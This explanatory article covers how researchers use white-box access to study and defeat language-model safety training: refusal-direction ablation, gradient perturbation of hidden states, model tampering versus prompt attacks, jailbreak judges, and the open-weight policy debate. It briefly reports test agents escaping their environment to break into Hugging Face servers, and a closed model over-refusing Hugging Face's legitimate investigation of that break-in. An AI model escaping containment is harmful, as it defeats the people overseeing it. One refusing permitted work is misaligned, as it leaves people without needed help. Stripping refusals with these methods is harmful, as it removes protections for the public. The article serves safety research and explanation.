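# What white-box access to a language model's hidden states reveals about safety training

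## What are hidden states, gradients and safety training?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a vast amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse requests for help with serious harm. Most people see only the requests they type and the replies they get. Someone who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, can also read and alter what the model computes in between. Researchers use this access to study how a model comes to refuse a request and how easily they can make that refusal fail.

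### One request through a transformer

Most current models are transformers or close relatives. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, a routine programming question. Software splits the request into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adds the fixed tokens of a chat template, which mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model then looks up an initial vector for each token, called its embedding, which is a list of typically a few thousand numbers.

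The embedding passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out details such as normalisation, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work on the token at position i as two additions:

aᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = aᵢ + MLP(aᵢ)

Attention brings in information only from the token itself and the tokens before it. The vector at "process" can therefore contain information about "kill" and "Python", but the vector at "kill" contains none about the harmless words that follow. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Both steps add to the vector instead of replacing it, which produces a running sum from the embedding to the last layer. This sum is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A hidden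 state is the list of numbers the model holds for one token at one layer; papers also call it an activation or a latent state.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A refusal is likely to begin with words like "I'm sorry", and whatever makes those words likely has to pass through the hidden states first. Arditi and colleagues therefore concentrate on the template tokens that follow the request, where attention can draw on all of it.

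### Why researchers look for directions

A hidden state with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Most researchers look for directions in this space, because nobody can interpret the point number by number. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's processing to setting thousands of sliders at once. Each slider's position represents how far the hidden state lies along one direction, and many of these directions correspond to some property of the input that helps prediction.

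The idea that neural networks store concepts in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. An early hint came from word vectors, where the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman". The architecture also gives a reason to expect it, because layers read the residual stream by multiplying it by matrices, and a matrix can easily pick out a direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, review theoretical work that derives linear structure from the way models learn to predict the next token. They point out that these proofs cover only the last layer, while much of the experimental work concerns the middle layers.

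The usual test is a linear probe. A researcher collects hidden states from inputs that have a property and from inputs that lack it, then fits a vector w and a number b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

gives the probability that hidden state h belongs to an input with the property (σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1). If the probe does well on new inputs, the property is linearly readable at that layer, and researchers commonly interpret w as the direction of the concept, as *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) explains.

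A probe's accuracy depends heavily on how the researcher defines the property. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for distinguishing white stones from black ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, but the same kind of probe reached 99% at the fourth layer when distinguishing "my stone" from "your stone". A poor result can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong concept to probe for.

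Finding information in a model's hidden states does not show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers add a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, which is called steering, and check whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model wrote more about the bridge.

Models represent the days of the week on a circle, so not every concept is a single direction. The claim that some concepts are directions is well supported but hard to refute, because failing to find a direction for one concept doesn't rule out directions for others. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, the location within it, the definition of the concept and the dataset. The same caution applies to harmfulness and refusal,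 including the "refusal directions" that researchers remove or add to switch refusals off and on.

### What a gradient is

To find out which internal changes matter, a researcher first picks a score, meaning any single number that depends on the model's output. The log-probability that a reply opens with a refusal would do. The gradient of that score with respect to a hidden state h is a list g with one entry for each number in h, and each entry gives the rate at which the score changes when that number moves a little. For a small change δ,

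score(h + δ) ≈ score(h) + g · δ

The score rises fastest when δ points along g, falls fastest when δ points the opposite way, and barely changes when δ is at right angles to g. This approximation holds only near h. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the entries of g in one backward pass through the network, which takes far less computation than trying thousands of changes one at a time.

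Researchers can compute the gradient with respect to the weights, the input or the hidden states, and each has a different use. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. The optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score on a batch of examples, and the change stays in the model for every later user. With the weights fixed, the gradient with respect to the input indicates which tokens the score is sensitive to. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) notes that robustness tests often use such gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail. The search is harder for text because words can't be changed by small amounts, so the gradient, which is taken with respect to the embedding, only hints at which real word to try. With the weights and prompt both fixed, the gradient with respect to the hidden states shows how a change at one layer would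 alter the outcome. Hidden states are continuous, so researchers can follow this gradient directly, and the change lasts only for that run.

### How developers train a model to refuse

Safety training comes after pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with suitable refusals and adjust the model's weights to make the tokens of those refusals more probable.

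Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between replies. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) names the common variants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two replies is better, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI system supplies the comparisons. Of the 13 open models that Arditi and colleagues studied, the Qwen and Yi models had gone through fine-tuning alone, and the Gemma and Llama models through preference optimisation.

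A more recent approach trains the model to reason about safety in writing before it answers. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), for example, the model writes its reasoning and then gives a labelled decision, and its reward depends partly on that decision.

All of these methods score either the text a model produces, including any written reasoning, or the probabilities it assigns to text. Training uses the weight gradient to change the weights in ways that improve the score, without specifying which internal computation should lead to a refusal. A model that works out that a request is harmful would therefore get the same score as one that reacts to alarming words, on any training set where the two rules agree. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) found that Meta's Llama 2 refused many harmless questions containing words like "kill", and attributed this to the model being too sensitive to certain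 words and phrases. The paper's evidence comes only from replies, which cannot establish what the model computed to produce them.

### Black-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies evaluations by how much access the evaluator has to the model. With black-box access, the evaluator can send inputs and examine outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the hidden states, the gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access falls between the two. For example, a developer might disclose the probabilities of output tokens or some hidden states. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, where the evaluator can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. Fine-tuning, gradient-based tests and any intervention on hidden states require white-box or de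 facto white-box access.

An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, gives every user white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that developers of the most capable closed models often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning included, and give them days when they need weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations. Outsiders who want to study safety training through a model's internals therefore depend largely on open-weight models, and whether their findings carry over to closed models has to be tested separately.

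### How researchers count a failure

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. To measure the effect of a jailbreak or an internal intervention, researchers give the model a fixed set of harmful requests and report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that a judge counts as answered. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model.

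HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image, in categories including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, copyright violations and misinformation. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, each paired with a benign request on the same topic. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) contains 313 forbidden questions in six categories, chosen so that a good answer includes facts that can be checked. XSTest instead tests for over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request. It has 250 safe questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. For example, it contrasts "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". Röttger and colleagues labelled models' replies to XSTest by hand. Llama 2, with its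 original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%.

The cheapest judge is phrase matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases for about 215,000 replies, at no cost. The method errs when a model apologises and then complies, and when it refuses in words that are not on the list. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 replies:

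| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Phrase matching does so badly because not refusing is a different thing from helping. Souly and colleagues built their score around that difference. A model judge decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

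score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A rambling or empty reply scores close to zero even though the model never declined. The two methods can therefore give very different success rates. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models on requests translated into languages with little training data. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a model judge following the StrongREJECT instructions gave 2.7%. They read 50 replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

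Replacing the phrase list with a model does not fully solve the problem, because model judges also disagree with one another. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same instructions and the same 900 replies, and the share they labelled as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The three smallest judges tended to label harmful answers "evasive". On a second set of 900 replies, one of these three labelled nothing as compliant but still agreed with the reference judge 78.0% of the time, because most of the replies were plain refusals. Bin Safi had no ground truth for the full sets, so the spread does not show which judge was right, but people who labelled a small sample found a higher rate of compliance than the reference judge did.

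Results depend on the test set-up as well as the judge. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the permitted length of the reply could shift phrase-matching results by up to 30%, and they fixed the length at 512 tokens. The number of attempts also matters. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time.

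Experiments on hidden states are especially prone to these errors. Changing a model's internals can damage it so badly that it writes nonsense, which phrase matching would count as a successful attack on its safety training because it contains no apology. Arditi and colleagues therefore report both a phrase-based refusal score and a safety score from Llama Guard 2, which classifies the content of the reply. A drop in the refusal score shows only that fewer replies contain stock refusal phrases, so researchers also need to find harmful content before they can say that the model complied.

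## What does it mean to attack a model's internal representations?

Attacking a language model's internal representations means deliberately changing the numbers the model computes from a prompt, or the weights it uses to compute them, so that the model misbehaves. For example, the change might make it answer a request it would otherwise refuse. This requires white-box access, unlike the more obvious method of changing the prompt. Researchers call this an attack even when they are testing a model to make it safer.

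### Four places to disturb a model

| Place | What changes | Who can change it | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | The text the model reads | Anyone who can send the model a message | An ordinary user could cause this failure |
| Token embeddings | The vectors that stand for the tokens, before the first layer | Anyone who runs the model from its weights | The model fails close to a real input, though perhaps on nothing a person could type |
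| Hidden states | The residual stream at one or more layers | Anyone who runs the model from its weights | The later layers can turn a slightly different internal state into a harmful reply |
| Weights | The numbers that training adjusted | Anyone who holds the weights, and customers of a fine-tuning service | A modified copy of the model misbehaves on ordinary prompts |

An attacker can only swap one prompt token for another, but can change embeddings, hidden states and weights by any amount. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that an embedding is the network's first hidden state. Researchers therefore often group embedding attacks with attacks on deeper layers.

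Changing a model's hidden states at one layer tests only how the later layers respond. Suppose a researcher alters the hidden states at layer 20 and the model complies with a harmful request. This shows that the layers after 20 can produce a harmful reply from the altered states. The layers before 20 may still have represented the request as harmful.

Changing a model's weights raises a different problem, because fine-tuning can teach the model something new as well as bring out what it already had. A model that gives hazardous answers after very little fine-tuning probably already had the ability, but one that gives them after thousands of new examples may have learned them from those examples.

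### From altered images to altered hidden states

Gradient-based attacks are older than large language models. In 2012 and 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to fool classifiers such as support vector machines. Christian Szegedy and colleagues soon showed that deep image-recognition networks were also vulnerable, and could mislabel a picture after a change too slight for a person to notice. By 2020 researchers were using gradients to pick candidate replacement tokens in attacks on language models, and by 2023 automated searches of this kind could make safety-trained chat models comply with harmful requests. Other researchers changed the vectors inside a model directly instead of searching for words. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues perturbed the hidden layers of large image models in 2018, and from 2019 several groups perturbed word embeddings to train more robust language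 models. In 2023 Stanislav Fort demonstrated that language models can be very sensitive to changes deeper inside. A year later Casper and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to behave well under such changes, a method called latent adversarial training.

Since then, researchers have begun to compare attacks that target different parts of the same models. Defences against prompt-based attacks have also improved. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads succeeded less often as 2025 went on. But sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

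### Searching for a small change

Let s(h) be a refusal score for hidden state h, where a higher score makes a refusal more likely. The researcher looks for a change d that solves

minimise s(h + d), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖d‖ is the length of the change and ε is the largest length the researcher allows. Without this limit the problem would be uninteresting, because a big enough change can turn any hidden state into any other. As long as d stays small enough for the linear approximation to hold, the best change of length ε points directly against the gradient g:

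d = −ε g / ‖g‖

If the score s is exactly linear, moving the hidden state h a distance ε directly against the score's gradient g reduces the score by ε‖g‖, and the shortest change that brings a positive score to zero has length s(h) / ‖g‖.

A hidden state with only two numbers, x and y, makes this easy to check. Suppose

s = 0.6x + 0.8y − 2

and the toy model refuses when s is above zero. At h = (5, 2) the score is 3 + 1.6 − 2 = 2.6, so the model refuses. The gradient is (0.6, 0.8) everywhere, and its length is 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Each unit of movement against it therefore lowers the score by 1. A step of length 2.6 subtracts 1.56 from x and 2.08 from y and reaches (3.44, −0.08), where the score is 2.064 − 0.064 − 2 = 0. Any further step in that direction makes the model comply.

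A step of the same length at right angles to the gradient, along (0.8, −0.6), moves the hidden state to (7.08, 0.44) but leaves the score at 2.6. A researcher can therefore tell little about a change's effect from its length without also knowing its direction.

In two dimensions, random guessing would soon find a direction that worked, but real hidden states have thousands of dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction of length 1 has some overlap with each of 4,096 perpendicular axes, one of which can be the gradient. The squares of these overlaps add up to 1, so the average square is 1/4,096 and the typical overlap is its square root, 1/64. If the gradient again has length 1, a random step of length 2.6 typically changes the score by only about 0.04, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. Reaching zero along a direction with that overlap would take a step of length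 about 166. Fewer than one random direction in a billion would be at least a tenth as effective as the gradient.

An attacker with access to gradients can calculate how to change a model's hidden states instead of guessing. A model can therefore withstand a lot of random noise in its hidden states and still fail under a small, well-chosen change. For this reason, Casper and colleagues used random changes as a baseline for changes of the same size picked by an optimiser.

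The linear approximation fails further from h, so optimisers take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling d back whenever it exceeds the limit. The entries of a hidden state also vary over different ranges, so a change of 1 may be small for one entry and large for another. Casper and colleagues tried measuring the length of d relative to each entry's usual spread, but found no clear difference in results. They also kept all altered values between the lowest and highest values of any entry in the unaltered batch, to reduce the risk of pushing the model into a region unrelated to its normal operation.

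### Does this matter if users can't edit hidden states?

People who use a hosted model can only send it text, so they can't add a vector to its hidden states at layer 20. One view is that a failure that occurs only after such a change endangers nobody, and that developers would do better to spend their time on prompts.

Open-weight models remove the barrier, and CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that altered versions with their refusals suppressed are already easy to find. But anyone who can edit a model's hidden states can also edit its weights, and an edit to the weights lasts, so the ability to perturb hidden states adds little for someone set on misuse. Developers of open-weight models therefore have reason to worry about tampering in general, but this doesn't explain why they should study hidden states in particular.

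Attacks on hidden states are also relevant to hosted models, because internal changes may stand in for harmful prompts that nobody has found yet. Casper and colleagues perturb hidden states because the space of prompts is too large to search, not because they are worried about an attacker who can reach those states. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 10¹⁰² different strings of 20 tokens. Inputs that differ on the surface but mean similar things should lead to similar hidden states, so Casper and colleagues expect some failures to be easier to trigger by activating the circuitry behind them directly than by finding a prompt that does so.

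The logic resembles a safety margin. Let h now stand for the hidden states at every position of one layer, since a new prompt can alter all of them. Some small changes to h match what a real prompt would produce, and others do not. A search over all of them covers every case in the smaller group, so

lowest score over all small changes ≤ lowest score over small changes that some prompt produces

If no change within the limit makes the model comply, no prompt whose hidden states fall within that limit can make it comply either. A developer who could show this would rule out all such prompts without writing any of them.

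The inequality is difficult to use in practice for two reasons. If an optimiser finds no failure, one may still exist, because the search may have been poor. The guarantee also covers only prompts whose hidden states are near h, whereas a jailbreak may look nothing like the original request and may produce hidden states far from h.

When an internal change makes a model comply, there may be no prompt that has the same effect. Casper and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the computation from one layer to the next usually does not reach every possible state, so real inputs cannot produce all of them. They regard this as an advantage for training, since internal attacks can cover failures that developers have missed, but it is a drawback for estimating danger, because some of the failures these attacks uncover will never occur. Only an experiment can show whether internal attacks and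 prompt attacks succeed on the same models.

### How well does tampering predict prompt attacks?

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether "model tampering", their term for any attack that changes hidden states or weights, could warn evaluators about prompt attacks the evaluators had not tried. They compare this approach to designing a building to hold several times the load it will ever carry.

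Most of the models Che and colleagues tested had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm. They saved eight copies of the model during training with each method and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing gets about 25% right.

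They then attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. Each of the other six perturbed the embeddings, perturbed the hidden states, deleted the least important weights (pruning), fine-tuned the model on harmless text, or fine-tuned it adversarially in one of two ways. Each attack had to work on any question in the set. This requirement matters because an optimiser with enough freedom can force a model to output almost anything, including information it doesn't contain. A single change that improves answers to many unseen questions is much better evidence that the knowledge is still in the model.

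The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. In the best version from each unlearning method, accuracy fell to between 24% and 32%, which looks like near-complete removal of the knowledge. The best prompt attack on each of these models raised accuracy to between 27% and 39%. The best tampering attack raised it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. Accuracy reached only 36% for the eighth, TAR, but its models often could not write fluently, so their resistance is of little practical use. For six of the eight methods, a single update to the weights recovered more than 25 percentage points, so the models are unlikely to have learned the material anew.

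An evaluator who had tried only the prompt attacks would have concluded that most of the unlearning had worked. Tampering also took less compute. The most compute-intensive prompt search used up to 25,600 forward passes, while the attack on hidden states used 600 forward and 600 backward passes.

Che and colleagues compared tampering attacks with prompt attacks on 65 models. On 64 of them, the better of two adversarial fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. To see whether this held for an unfamiliar attack, colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran a private prompt attack that the rest of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or exceeded it on 60 of the 65 models. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what prompts might bring out, though the five exceptions show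 that a prompt attack can sometimes do better.

Second, models that were more vulnerable to embedding changes, hidden-state changes, pruning or harmless fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to the five prompt attacks. The correlations with the private attack were weaker, and only those for pruning and harmless fine-tuning were still clear. Che and colleagues also predicted each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under four other attacks. Allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst results from 0.77 to 0.83, but did not improve predictions of the average result.

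The evidence is stronger for changes to weights than for changes to hidden states. The bound comes entirely from fine-tuning, and the link between hidden-state attacks and prompt attacks was weakest in the test that best imitated an unforeseen threat. Also, 64 of the 65 models are snapshots from eight training methods applied to one original model, so they vary less than 65 unrelated models would. Che and colleagues accept that the models are not independent and treat their significance values as descriptive only. Success at recovering WMDP-Bio answers also only weakly predicted how the models did on the UK institute's own biology test, which measures the same general ability.

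The evidence for refusal is thinner still. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything, and scored the replies with the StrongREJECT judge. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on all eight models trained to refuse, and did worse only on the compliant one. But they found no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks, which they attributed to having only nine models. Tampering did correlate with a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs, though that result also comes from nine models.

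These results partly answer the objection about hosted models. Fine-tuning gives developers a useful but imperfect warning about prompts they have not tried, at least for suppressed knowledge in one family of models. If a model fails when its hidden states are changed, developers have reason to look for a prompt that causes the same failure, but the failure alone does not show that such a prompt exists.

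### How people described the risk of open weights in 2026

Users of open-weight models can reach all of a model's internals, so tampering features heavily in arguments about whether developers should release such models. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the agency recommended that the government prepare to monitor the models and act if their capabilities grew.

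The debate became much more intense in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The open-weight model approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). US officials accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of American models and raised the possibility of sanctions. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that China has rejected such accusations, and that the American response stirred fears of a ban on open-weight models.

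Technology companies including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft published it on its website, and more than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights let universities, small companies and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they point out that closed models can also leak, be misused or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

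An incident from the same month supports the last point. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with a closed commercial model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, a case of over-refusal. The company solved the problem by switching to a model it could control locally, the open-weight GLM 5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, as The Indian Express recounts in *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

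Open weights also benefit safety research that needs white-box access, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), which releases frontier open-weight models itself. It nevertheless describes the risks in detail. Developers of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it, watch for abuse or withdraw it. Anyone with enough skill can fine-tune away its safety training and pass the altered copy on to people who lack that skill. Users can also accidentally weaken the safety training by fine-tuning the model on ordinary data, and a repaired version helps only those who choose to install it.

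Tse et al. qualify these claims in two ways that public discussion often leaves out. The largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so for now the risk of their deliberate misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Tse et al. also found no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes humans more likely to lose control of AI than releasing a closed model does.

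A company that hosts a model can filter requests, monitor accounts and ban users. Someone who downloads the model avoids these safeguards but still gets the safety training, because it is in the weights. A cybersecurity professor who told CBS News that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone" was right about filters and monitoring, but the refusals remain until someone removes them. How difficult they are to remove depends on how training stored them.

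Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, declined to sign the letter but said that his company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they widen access, strengthen competition at least for some uses and give customers more control. But he disagrees with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders, and considers the opposite at least as likely. His main example is biology, where he fears that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

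The Hugging Face incident concerns computer security, where a defender can start using a model within hours, so it does not settle this dispute. Openness could favour defenders in one field and attackers in another. Both sides also have commercial interests. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, though Amodei denies that this shapes his position.

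How much risk an open release seems to add also depends on what it is compared with. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. By this standard, an open-weight model that can give harmful answers does not necessarily add risk, because a determined person might get the same answers elsewhere. The comparison changes as models improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability that its developer can contain with filters and monitoring, an open model without those protections may have the same ability within a year.

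*Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as evidence that they are safe. The signatories of the letter want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory pre-release tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would use the results to judge whether openness adds risk. The case for testing first is stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer who discovers a harm after releasing the weights cannot undo the release. Tse and colleagues agree and recommend more cautious thresholds for open releases.

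A test of this kind has to include tampering to measure the risk under debate. The Singapore Consensus says that assessing an open-weight model's worst case requires studying the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Developers have not always done this. Che and colleagues observe that Meta's published accounts of its pre-release safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3, two of the most widely studied open-weight families, mention no tampering attacks.

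## Is refusal one direction in the hidden states, or several?

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream controlled refusal in each of the 13 open chat models they examined, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the direction, the model answered harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Researchers have since found other directions that pass the same tests. They have also asked whether a model uses the same direction when it declines for lack of knowledge, or when the request is in Tajik.

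### The line between two averages

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They averaged the hidden states within each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean of h on harmful prompts − mean of h on harmless prompts

Researchers call the vector r the difference in means. It points from the average hidden state for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones, and its length is the distance between them. Averaging cancels whatever is specific to a single prompt, such as its topic, but keeps anything that differs consistently between the two groups.

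The calculation gives a different vector for each layer and each token position after the request. The researchers tested these vectors on separate validation prompts and chose one based on how well it switched refusal off and on and how little removing it changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests. They excluded the final layers because a direction there might represent only an opening word such as "I". Removing it would then stop the model from writing "I cannot" without changing whatever led it to refuse.

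To remove the direction they used directional ablation. Let r̂ be r rescaled to length 1. At every layer and every token, the hidden state h becomes

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

The overlap r̂ · h measures how far h lies along the direction, and the formula subtracts that much of r̂ from h. If r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 2), the overlap is 3 + 1.6 = 4.6, so ablation subtracts 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68) and leaves (2.24, −1.68). The new overlap is 1.344 − 1.344 = 0. A linear probe that reads along r̂ with b = 0 now gives σ(0) = 0.5, which favors neither class. Ablation preserves information at right angles to r̂, so the overlap with (0.8, −0.6) is 2.8 both before and after.

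Ablation lowers the toy refusal score from the previous section, 0.6x + 0.8y − 2, from 2.6 to −2, so the toy model complies. It moves the hidden state by 4.6 when just over 2.6 would be enough, but the researcher needs no gradient and doesn't have to decide how far to move the hidden state.

The opposite test adds r to the hidden states at one layer, which shifts a harmless prompt towards the harmful average. Suppose the toy r has length 3, so r = (1.8, 2.4). A harmless prompt at (1, 1) has a score of −0.6. Adding r moves it to (2.8, 3.4) and raises its score to 2.4, so the toy model refuses.

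### Removing and adding the direction in real models

Without any intervention, the 13 models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 labeled many of the replies unsafe, so the models were answering the requests rather than producing incoherent text that merely lacked an apology. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests from Alpaca. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

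In the yoga reply, the model refuses and invents a reason for refusing. Arditi and colleagues accept that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger", and they call it the "refusal direction" only to describe its effect. Anyone with an open model's weights can also edit them to remove the direction permanently.

HarmBench gave less uniform results. The researchers tested the permanent version, which is mathematically equivalent to ablation, on 159 of its harmful behaviours, with and without each model's default system prompt. The attack success rates were:

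| Model | Unaltered | Direction removed, system prompt kept | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The last column matters most for judging the risk of misuse, because someone who runs a model from its weights can leave out the system prompt. The middle column matters more for testing the claim that refusal depends on one direction. With its system prompt included, Llama 2 70B gave a harmful answer only 4.4% of the time, even after the direction was removed at every layer. Some of the failed attempts may have been poor answers instead of refusals, but a gap this wide suggests that Llama 2 has another mechanism for refusing. Its system prompt contains explicit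 safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, though the researchers' further analysis suggested that the wording alone does not explain the difference between the models.

Removing the direction did little damage to general ability. In the largest model from each of the five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. But scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat popular falsehoods, fell in all five models, by between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects on which a model might reasonably refuse to go along with a question. If so, a model that no longer refuses would be expected to score somewhat lower. It is also possible that the difference in means captured something besides refusal, which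 was removed along with it.

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They showed that a direction with these effects exists in each model, but did not try to show that there is only one.

### Letting an optimiser look for the direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for refusal directions that met two criteria. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and subtracting more should make it steadily less likely. Removing it altogether should make the model answer harmful requests it had refused, without changing its behaviour on harmless requests.

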